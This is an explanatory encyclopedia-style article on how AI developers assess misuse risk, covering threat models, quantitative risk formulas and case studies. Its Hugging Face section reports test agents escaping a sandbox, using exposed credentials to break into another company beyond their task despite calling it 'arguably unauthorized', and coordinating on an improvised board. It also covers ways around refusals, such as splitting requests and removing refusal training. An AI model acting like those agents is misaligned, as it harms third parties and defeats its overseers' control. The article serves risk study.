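# Assessing the misuse risk of advanced AI systems as their capabilities grow

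## What misuse risk is and how it is assessed

Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do harm. Companies that build general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, estimate this risk both before and after they release a new system, because abilities that help a virologist or a security engineer can also help a person planning an attack. The companies use the estimate to decide what the system will refuse to do, who may use it, and occasionally whether to release it to the public at all.

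The assessment usually starts from a foundation model. An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs fit the examples. A foundation model is trained on data broad enough that people can adapt it to many different tasks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second draft of voluntary guidelines for developers. "Dual-use" means useful for good and for harm. The guidelines narrow the term "foundation model" to models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and that either perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety or could easily be modified to do so. This definition includes models that refuse dangerous requests.

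People usually use an AI model as part of a system, which also includes the developer's instructions to the model, tools such as web search or code execution, filters on inputs and outputs, and rules on who can log in. The same model can therefore be part of several systems, some much riskier than others.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind blog post by Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The technical paper behind the post, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), focuses on a stricter level, "Exceptional AGI", which is a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Researchers dispute whether today's strongest systems qualify. A misuse assessment tracks particular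 abilities, such as finding flaws in software, and a system can have one of those while lacking many others, so the assessment does not depend on settling that dispute.

### Misuse and the other ways AI can cause harm

Shah and colleagues say that misuse occurs when a human deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Use includes asking the system for help, modifying it, or setting it up to run somewhere else, so a person who downloads a model and retrains it to stop refusing is also misusing it. Because misuse must go against the developer's wishes, the definition doesn't cover a developer who builds a system to do harm.

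The same paper sets misuse beside three other risk areas. A blackout can serve to tell them apart:

- **Misuse:** a hacker instructs an AI system to attack the power grid, and it does.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system that runs the grid knowingly causes the blackout, though its developer never wanted that. "Knowingly" has a generous sense in the paper. The reason for the harmful output has to lie in the system or its training, where one could in principle find it; the system need not be able to state it.
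- **Mistakes:** the AI system overloads a transmission line and burns it out, because nothing has informed it that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** many companies and AI systems, each behaving acceptably, react to one another in a way that brings the grid down. Correcting any one of them would not have prevented it.

The paper separates these areas by where the bad intent lies, if there is any, because the remedies depend on it. A developer can vet, monitor and ban a hostile user, but those measures don't help much if the AI system itself is hostile. The paper describes the areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. In its example of overlap, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its parameters, which calls for defences against both misuse and misalignment.

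### Likelihood, severity and the harms on the list

Risk has two components, the probability of a harm and its severity. The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines it that way, and so does the international product-safety guide used in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them.

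Suppose that 100 people a year seriously attempt a certain kind of attack, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is 100 × 0.0001 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year. If an AI system triples each attacker's chance of success, the toll rises to 30. If another 100 people a year also try because attacks have become easier, it rises to 60. The 50 deaths a year that the system adds are the part that matters for judging it, and the US guidelines call this the marginal risk. In practice, nobody has such precise numbers, so developers rely on ranges, tiers and expert judgement.

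Multiplying likelihood by severity also hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare large ones. Ten expected deaths a year could mean ten separate accidents each year or one disaster a century that kills a thousand people, and the two call for different handling. When harms are frequent but limited, a developer can release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Shah and colleagues argue that this fails for severe harm, because the first incident may already be intolerable. They define severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold to society. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

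Societies already prevent most deliberate large-scale harm, partly by stopping attempts and partly by discouraging them. AI could weaken both kinds of protection. Shah and colleagues argue that it could give one person weapons expertise and the equivalent of a large workforce, help that person avoid surveillance, and remove the need for human accomplices, all before laws and institutions have had time to adjust. They add that AI may also help defenders, and that it is unclear whether it will make detection easier or harder overall.

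Developers concentrate on a short list of harms. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five conditions for including a harm on the company's list: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new (beyond what people could already cause) and either instantaneous or irremediable. The following harms recur across developers' and governments' lists.

**Biological weapons** are the top concern for most developers. Defence is especially hard, an infection can spread far beyond the place of attack, and the barriers to entry are fairly low. Developers fear both that AI could help experts make more dangerous agents and that it could guide an amateur through acquiring and releasing a known one.

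Risk assessments usually group chemical weapons with biological ones because a model could lower the barriers to both for people without training. Chemical weapons are ranked as a lower risk because chemicals do not reproduce.

**Nuclear and radiological weapons** are on the list because of the scale of the damage they could cause, though developers do less to address them. OpenAI points out that building a working nuclear weapon takes considerable classified expertise and fissile material that is hard to get, and that no one can study the matter fully outside a classified setting.

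**Cyberattack** is included because AI systems are well suited to working with software. Much information about attack methods is public, defence is difficult, and a system that could run attacks from start to finish would let one group carry out far more of them.

**Manipulation**, which includes influence operations and election interference, is a less settled category of misuse risk. AI could make political persuasion cheaper or more effective, and it can hold many conversations at once without tiring. OpenAI includes manipulation in the governance framework but calls its own approach exploratory, and it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

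Two further entries on OpenAI's lists, loss of control and AI self-improvement, mostly concern what an AI system might do without a malicious user. The U.S. AI Safety Institute includes harms that are already happening, such as sexual abuse imagery of children and intimate images made without consent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its safety policy, tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These lists change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, an August article in The Next Web (Constantin, 2026), reported that the company was revising the policy.

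### One round of assessment

For example, a developer about to train a new model might worry that an amateur with some basic laboratory training could use it to make a known pathogen.

A misuse risk assessment begins with a description of the threat, ideally written before the model is trained. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks for this description to cover who the attacker is, what chain of tasks leads to the harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what the harm would be. Evidence from similar models already in use can inform it, as can knowledge of obstacles that AI does not affect, such as controls on materials. The same capability may need several descriptions, since a criminal gang and a state would use a model's ability to find software flaws differently. This step is also the least developed in practice. Ziosi and colleagues judge that methods for anticipating misuse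 remain immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Next the developer measures the capability. It would be unethical to let an amateur try to make a pathogen, so testers use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice exam on laboratory methods or a trial in which volunteers attempt a difficult but harmless task with the model's help. Cheap automated tests usually come first. If the model does badly on them even though the testers tried hard to get its best performance, that is evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because answering exam questions is not the same as guiding someone through months of laboratory work, so the developer follows up with slower and more expensive tests. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level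 of ability fixed beforehand at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model that falls well short of the threshold needs no special safeguards against this threat, and the developer can argue for release on that basis alone.

If the system is capable enough to give dangerous help, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers. A red team, a group whose job is to get that help out of the system anyway, then attacks the safeguards. Real attackers may have far more time, so Shah and colleagues would give the team advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with looser ones. They also want the team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, whose blind spots it might otherwise share.

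Assessors use the results to estimate the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. This risk depends on the release as well as the model, including how many people will get access and how much they can do with it. This estimate is the least certain step, because red-teaming can show how hard it is to reach the dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. For example, assessors can't convert thirty hours of expert effort to break a filter into a number of expected deaths. The US guidelines suggest leaving a margin of safety, and a wider one where the harm is more serious or the estimate less certain.

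The developer then decides whether to release the system, restrict it to a smaller group, add protections and test again, or wait. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk. When it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

After release, the developer monitors the system for misuse. Automated tools flag suspicious cases for human reviewers, and outside researchers and the public report what they find. If people are misusing the system in a way nobody had foreseen, the original description of the threat was incomplete, so the developer revises it and repeats the assessment from that step.

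### Why one assessment is not enough

An assessment made before release applies to the conditions at that time, which later change. For example, developers update the model, and customers may be able to train it further on their own data. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone can alter the model, and the release cannot be reversed.

The tools and techniques used with a model can matter as much as the model itself. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by enabling tool use and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques. Someone can discover such a technique months after release, and if it works through ordinary access, every user gains an ability that the developer never tested. For this reason, OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound.

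A system's users and what they know also change. Once someone publishes a way around a safeguard, it spreads, and a system released to millions of people after a trial with a few hundred will reach users with different motives and skills.

Changes in the other tools available to attackers are harder to account for. A developer can guard its system well and still prevent little misuse if an attacker can switch to a rival's less guarded one. Better alternatives also lower the measured marginal risk of any one system. If five others would give the same help, a sixth adds almost nothing, even though the danger to the public has grown. Whether a model counts as dangerous can therefore depend on which tools it is compared against. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to compare against the tools attackers already have, including existing models. OpenAI, in its tier for biological and chemical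 help to novices, compares against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as the industry advances.

A developer's assessment of a model may change even before release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capabilities under its own policy. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

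## Why a system that follows instructions is hard to assess

OpenAI's finding about Astra concerned what the model can do, but the harm from releasing it also depends on who uses it and for what. Astra, like nearly all general-purpose AI systems, is an instruction-following system, which means that its developer trained it to do what users ask within limits the developer sets. An inspector can learn most of what matters about a chess program by examining it, because its programmers gave it a single purpose. An instruction-following system gets its purpose from each user, so a bank's security team and a thief can both use the same model to search the bank's software for flaws. Studying the model won't show which kind of user it will have.

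The assessment therefore has to establish what the system could do if it always complied and for whom it will comply. The added risk depends on how much the system helps each attacker, multiplied by the share of attackers it helps. In the earlier example of 100 attackers, tripling each one's chance of success added 20 expected deaths a year, on the unstated assumption that the system helped all of them. If it helps only one attacker in ten, it adds 2. Either factor can change without the other. A better model gives more help to each attacker, while a newly published way around refusals can increase the share of attackers helped even if the model stays the same.

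### Capability and compliance

Testing a finished system is a poor way to measure its capability. Suppose testers ask one 100 questions about laboratory methods and get 8 correct answers. The model may be unable to answer the other 92, or it may be able to answer them but refuse. The difference matters because people can get around refusals. A user can find a phrasing that avoids them, a customer can train the model further, and a thief who copies the parameters can remove the refusal training altogether. If the model can't answer the questions, getting around refusals won't produce the answers unless someone also teaches them to the model.

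For that reason, developers measure capability on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, and leave the usual filters off. OpenAI (2026) took a similar approach to estimate the upper limit of its models' hacking ability. It reduced their refusals of cyber requests and ran them without the classifiers, separate models that block high-risk activity in its public products. The models may still have refused some requests, so even this setup could understate their ability.

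A helpful-only score doesn't measure who can get dangerous help. Two companies could build on the same model, one selling access to anybody with an email address and the other only to hospitals it has checked, and the score would be the same for both. To measure who can get that help, testers need to try the finished system, with its filters, account checks and monitoring, in the ways different users would. Shah and colleagues treat the two measurements as versions of one exercise, in which testers try to misuse the system themselves, first with every safeguard off and then with the safeguards on.

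Whether a system helps with a request can depend on who is asking. OpenAI runs a trusted access programme that lets selected security teams use its models for defence. The same model may therefore help one customer with a request but refuse another customer who asks for the same thing, and the developer may have intended both outcomes. A single refusal rate for the finished system would not show this difference.

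### Why a request does not show its purpose

To help the right people and refuse the wrong ones, a system has to tell them apart, usually from little more than what they type. Often that isn't enough. A pupil who asks for an essay on the causes of the First World War may want an example to learn from or something to hand in as her own. The request and the best answer are the same in both cases. Much of biology and computer security is dual-use in the same way, with far higher stakes.

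Asking the pupil why she wants the essay doesn't help much, because she can say that she is a teacher preparing a sample answer and the system can't check. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, argues that users who openly state harmful intent are often unsophisticated, since capable ones would hide it. A developer that counts only openly malicious requests will therefore miss many of the people it should worry about most. Users may also not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in that position could describe her project honestly to an AI system and still be helping to build a weapon.

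The pupil can also get the system to write the essay without asking for one. She asks for a list of causes, then an outline, then a paragraph "as an example", and finally help with the style. A good tutor might do any one of these things.

Dividing a harmful project into small requests works well against a filter that judges each request alone, because each request is only weak evidence of harm. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is working on such a project, and that this user is twice as likely as any other to send each of the requests it involves. After one request, the chance that the sender is the harmful user is only about 2 in 10,000. After ten requests from the same account, if each counts as independent evidence, the odds have grown by a factor of 1,024 and the chance is about 9%. The history is far more informative than any single request, but a developer who bans the account at that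 point will still be wrong about nine times in ten. If the user spreads the ten requests over ten accounts, the chance for each account falls back to about 2 in 10,000. Anthropic reports that weapons developers split their work across many sessions to conceal its purpose.

Looking at more of the user's activity together solves the problem of divided requests. It doesn't solve the other two problems, because even a complete record of a dual-use project can fit either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

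### From advice to action

The system discussed so far only answers questions, which leaves the user with most of the work. Suppose the treasurer of a small charity wants to move its website to a new host. A chat system gives her ten correct steps, but at the fourth she gets an error message she doesn't understand, and she doesn't know enough to describe the problem well. Her own skill limits how much the advice can help.

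Suppose the system now has access to the old and new hosting accounts and permission to run commands. It carries out the steps itself, and when it gets an error message, it reads it and tries something else. The treasurer has to say what she wants, hand over the passwords and check that the site works. If she did the job herself, with an 80% chance of getting each of the ten steps right, and the steps were independent, she would finish it about 11% of the time. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 60% of the time, even for a user who knows nothing about servers.

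When a system only gives advice, assessors have to consider what a user with a harmful goal could do with a correct answer, including the steps where a beginner would probably fail. If the system can act for the user, the risk depends less on the user's skill and more on what the system can finish with little supervision. One person can also start many jobs at once. Anthropic found that in most of the cyber operations in its report, AI carried out or coordinated the work while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen.

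The size of the shift depends on how much of the work happens on a computer. A cyberattack can be carried out almost entirely on one. Growing a virus still takes a laboratory, materials and hands-on work, so the user's skill still matters a good deal in biology, even if the system does all the planning and analysis.

### A grant application for chikungunya research

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, sometimes for months. In this kind of research, scientists genetically alter a virus to give it new or enhanced properties, in this case a greater ability to spread and evade the immune system. Such work can help people develop vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application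 suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its own. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, and its developer built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests that Claude, Anthropic's model, would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days.

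Claude had been unavailable for the grant application, but it later wrote much of the code for routing biology requests to more permissive models, because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. It also helped edit later material from the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. Each job looked more innocent than the original request. Some of the work went to another company's model, so neither company could see all of it.

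It is hard to say whether this was misuse, because the definition depends on the user's purpose as well as the developer's wishes. The users went against Anthropic's wishes, but their purpose is unclear, and Anthropic says it doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant the research for a weapon, according to *Začelo se je*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. He added that finding such research at a military institute was worrying in itself.

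The circumstances are suspicious, but they don't prove misuse. A vaccine researcher in a blocked country has the same reason to disguise her location as a weapons researcher does. If a filter keeps refusing her legitimate questions, she also has a reason to look for a more permissive model. The military setting is stronger evidence, though armies also study infectious diseases to protect their own soldiers. If the programme resembled Biopreparat, even truthful answers from the applicant might not reveal its purpose. The published evidence shows a clear breach of Anthropic's rules but only possible misuse, although the company discusses the case under the heading of biological misuse.

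An assessor deciding how to release a model needs to know what would happen if the system helped everyone who sent requests like this applicant's, not whether she in particular is honest. Even if nearly all of them were honest, the few who weren't could justify blocking such requests when the possible harm is an epidemic. Honest scientists would then lose help they had every right to want. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't separate the two groups in highly technical dual-use work, and that developers also need information about the account and the institution behind it.

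This leaves much to the developer, whose wishes are part of the definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in a syndicated report that NDTV published that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are in an uncomfortable position because they are making value judgements for society without democratic oversight.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody could establish the user's purpose in the chikungunya case. The purpose of the people involved in the Hugging Face incident is clear, but the harm came from something they had not asked for.

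Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, meaning models that work through tools over many steps, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had put them in an environment without direct internet access, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use for installing software. They then used login credentials they had found exposed online, along with further flaws, to enter Hugging Face's systems in search of anything that would help them pass the test.

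Many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI reported in August that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. The agents had improvised a message board to share discoveries, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

People had told these agents to attack the software in the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". The people giving the instructions worked for the developer and wanted a measurement, so the incident was not misuse, even though it involved stolen credentials and a real victim.

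Under the scheme that Shah and colleagues use, the attack was misalignment if the agents knew they were doing something OpenAI did not intend, and a mistake if they did not. Evidence published in August suggests that they knew. OpenAI released a passage of reasoning in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then put the goal first. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that about 700 agents took part and that agents joined despite recognising that the attack lay outside their tasks. Earlier reporting had left open the possibility of a mistake. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account,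 as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may still be right that there was no malice, but misalignment in this sense doesn't require it.

A model's ability to break into a company still belongs in a misuse assessment, because that ability doesn't depend on why the model uses it. If a criminal had instructed the same agents to get into Hugging Face and copy its private data, that would have been misuse, and many of the technical steps could have been identical.

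The incident was also better evidence of that ability than a test score. The agents attacked a working company without access to its systems' source code, and the company's own security team detected and stopped them. OpenAI concluded that abilities it had previously called theoretical do apply in real-world settings. The ExploitGym results would not have revealed this, because breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. No person guided the attack step by step. OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, and it expects attackers to use groups of agents like these deliberately.

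This does not show that an OpenAI customer could have done the same in July. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Some could do far more reasoning than OpenAI's public products allow, and the agents pooled the work of many separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part, though a version with reduced safeguards also ran code on a Hugging Face server.

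OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do, switching off protections that might have stopped them. Without those protections, the isolated environment failed to contain the models.

OpenAI has since tested how its normal protections would have affected the models' behavior. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. This is reassuring about agents that exceed their orders, but it is much weaker evidence about misuse. Instructions to stay within bounds help prevent attacks that nobody requested, whereas a malicious user asks for the attack and will try to get around any safeguards. OpenAI's finding that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe is more relevant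 to misuse. But those answers came from agents working on an openly labelled hacking test, and an attacker would have good reason to disguise the request or divide it up.

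## Describing who could cause harm and how

How hard someone will work to disguise a request depends on who they are. A curious teenager might give up after a few refusals, while an intelligence service could keep a team on the problem for months. Assessors can't say much about how dangerous a system is until they have decided which attacker they are worried about. An assessment therefore begins with a threat model, which describes the threat, including who the attacker is.

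### The attacker, the target and the steps

The description of the attacker covers skill, money and motive. Skill and money determine what the attacker can do without AI, and so how much AI could help. A state weapons laboratory gains nothing from an explanation of methods its staff already know. Motive affects which harm the attacker would choose. A criminal gang that wants a ransom needs a victim who can pay, but a group that wants to kill as many people as possible doesn't have that constraint.

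In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine threat models of cyberattack in a project led by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They defined each model by its actor, target and method of attack, and reasoned that the motive follows from the actor and the method. They graded actors on a five-level scale from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. There were still far too many combinations of actor, target and method, so they kept attacks that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The nine models range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that spy on government and defence targets.

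The assessors then divide the attack into steps. Murray and colleagues took theirs from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection. They generally counted a tactic as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. They chose not to map an attack on one company's network in much more detail, because no single network is typical and there is little data at that level. Biology has no equivalent catalogue, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts. Assessors of biological attacks often work with broad steps such as planning, obtaining materials, production and release.

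For each step, the assessors ask how often attempts fail there and whether AI could change that. A step that stops most attempts is called a bottleneck.

### Turning the description into a number

A threat model becomes a quantitative risk model when assessors put numbers on its parts and multiply them, as in the earlier example of 100 attackers:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

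If an attack succeeds only when every step succeeds, its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

In this invented example, an attack has four steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplied together, these give 0.001, so one attempt in a thousand succeeds. There are 20 attempts a year, and a success would kill 10,000 people. Now suppose an AI system raises the chance at the second step from 0.2 to 0.6 and may also lead more people to try.

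| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 0.001 | 200 |
| AI helps with the second step | 20 | 0.003 | 600 |
| AI also draws in 10 more attempts | 30 | 0.003 | 900 |

Without AI, the attack would succeed about once in 50 years. In the last row, it would succeed about once in 11.

The steps that AI doesn't ease limit how much it can raise the expected deaths. Even if AI made the second step certain, the chance of success would be 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.005, so 199 in 200 attempts would still fail, and 20 attempts would lead to 1,000 expected deaths. The same increase in probability also raises expected deaths more at a hard step than at an easy one. Adding 0.4 to the chance at the second step tripled the expected deaths, but adding 0.4 at the first, from 0.5 to 0.9, would less than double them.

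This limit is much weaker if AI helps a little with every step. Suppose it raises each of the four chances by half, to 0.75, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. An assessor who examined each step separately might dismiss all four increases as small, but together they make the attack about five times as likely to succeed.

The example probably overstates the harm for two reasons. It gives the 10 newcomers the same chance of success as the other attackers, although people who try only because AI has made the attack look easier may be less skilled. Like the earlier example, it also leaves out safeguards and assumes that the system helps every attacker.

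### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps understates the risk if assessors estimate each one for an average attacker. Anyone who completes the third step in the example has shown skill at all three so far, so their chance of completing the fourth might be 0.5, even if an average attacker's would be 0.1. With that correction, the expected number of deaths from the attack would be 1,000 a year, even without AI.

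Murray and colleagues account for the dependence between steps by asking for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. This helps, but their models record each step only as a success or a failure. An intruder who gets into a network and leaves obvious traces counts the same as one who gets in unnoticed, although the first is more likely to fail later. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that later models include partial success.

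AI's abilities also tend to improve together. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. They say that most current risk models still treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. This assumption makes the results look more certain than they are. If experts have underestimated AI at one step, they have probably underestimated it at others, and the errors multiply instead of cancelling out.

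The SaferAI models partly avoid this problem. They tie the chances at different steps to the AI system's scores on two hacking tests, so a better system can raise several of those chances together. When the researchers combine the estimates, they also use only one expert's numbers in each calculation. An expert who is pessimistic about every step then produces a very high total, which would disappear if the calculation mixed in numbers from more optimistic experts.

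Directly modelling every connection between inputs would take a lot of work. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and somebody has to estimate how strongly each pair is related, if at all. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra estimates can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling the connections, which they see as a reason to keep the number of inputs small.

### What each stage of an attack costs

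Records of cyberattacks rarely show how often attempts fail at each step, because attackers don't publish their failures. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked at cost instead. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could make the expensive stages cheap. The cost of those stages has limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

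To find the stages that take the most resources, the researchers chose 13 major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Ten security experts at Google estimated how many days of work and how much money an attacker with the skill of a typical Google security expert and no AI tools would need to repeat each stage. The researchers valued the time at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that needed at least 10% of the total resources.

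Preparing the tools for the attack took about 36% of the resources on average, and gathering information about the target took 19%. Achieving the final goal once inside took about 18%, or 11% without SolarWinds. In the large data breaches, resources were spread more evenly across the stages, so AI would have to help with more of them to greatly reduce the resources needed for such an attack.

These cost shares add up, whereas the chances in the formula are multiplied together. If AI made preparing tools free, an average attack would still cost 64% of what it did before, while in the invented example, perfecting a single step made success five times as likely. But a lower cost can also increase the number of attempts, and the increase need not be proportional to the saving, because even a modest saving could turn an attack that is never profitable into one that usually is.

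The initial estimates for each case also came from only one or two experts, though a second expert reviewed those made by just one. The attacks were chosen for their exceptional impact, so they provide little evidence about where ordinary attempts fail. A beginner would probably struggle at different stages from a Google security expert.

Rodriguez and colleagues used the bottlenecks to choose 50 hacking challenges for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. It solved 11. Models have improved so much since early 2025 that the score is now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of results shows why it helps to analyze an attack stage by stage. The model succeeded 40% of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection, but only about 6% of the time at exploiting software flaws. The researchers found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often overlooked the skills needed to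 stay hidden.

### Putting numbers on nine cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate every term in the formula. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year, and they measured harm in dollars. For the baseline, meaning the risk without useful AI, they drew on reports from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, most of them written before criminals used AI widely. These sources often disagree, and victims sometimes hide an attack or never notice it.

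No records could show what would happen with AI, so Murray and colleagues asked experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the precedent of US nuclear regulators, who do the same for the risks of power plants. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered a single scenario, in which a fairly skilled gang attacks small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

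The experts estimated how each input would change if the gang had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then estimated again. With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each round. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty for one input.

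This work takes weeks or months, so the researchers used AI for the other eight scenarios. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. A program then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible yearly losses for each scenario.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected losses. The increase was largest for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. A hypothetical system that could solve every task in the two hacking tests raised the losses further. No single input explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main contributor.

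The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI appeared to help the victims slightly in the models. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down. But at least part of the apparent benefit comes from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by cutting off the rare, very expensive attacks.

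The researchers compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were much lower, sometimes by 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about these quantities, and their disagreement grew as the AI system became more capable. The number of people who would try is therefore among the least certain parts of the formula, but tests of AI systems mostly address the chance that an attempt succeeds.

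Jackson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the SaferAI models, warn that using AI to estimate the danger of AI means relying on the same kind of system that is under assessment. A sufficiently capable system might recognise what the questions are for and bias its answers.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but they defend publishing them because specific numbers let experts find where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may not discover that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other.

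### Attacks that nobody has listed

A risk model covers only the attacks that its developers thought of. Murray and colleagues excluded attacks by amateurs on critical infrastructure, such as power plants, because amateurs generally can't carry them out. This is sensible for a model of present risk, but AI might make such attacks possible. The formula handles them badly because if nobody attempts an attack today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. Modelers then have to guess the new number of attempts directly. Murray and colleagues say that an entirely new kind of attack would require a different approach.

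Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk. They describe a method that Wisakanto and colleagues developed to find more of the attacks that are missed. Analysts list the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and look for harms that each could lead to. They also work backwards from areas of society that could be harmed to the features of the system that would make the harm possible. This is more systematic than starting with familiar attacks, but people still have to imagine the connections between features and harms.

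Leaving out defenders can push the estimate in the other direction. The SaferAI models don't include new defences built in response to AI, because the researchers think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true at first, but it becomes less convincing the further ahead a model forecasts. The researchers say their models could be extended to include defenders.

### Forecasting a human-caused epidemic

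Cyberattacks happen every day, so modellers have at least some data on them, but they have almost none on deliberately caused epidemics. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the available studies of AI and biological risk as nascent and often speculative. Researchers have therefore asked people to forecast the overall risk.

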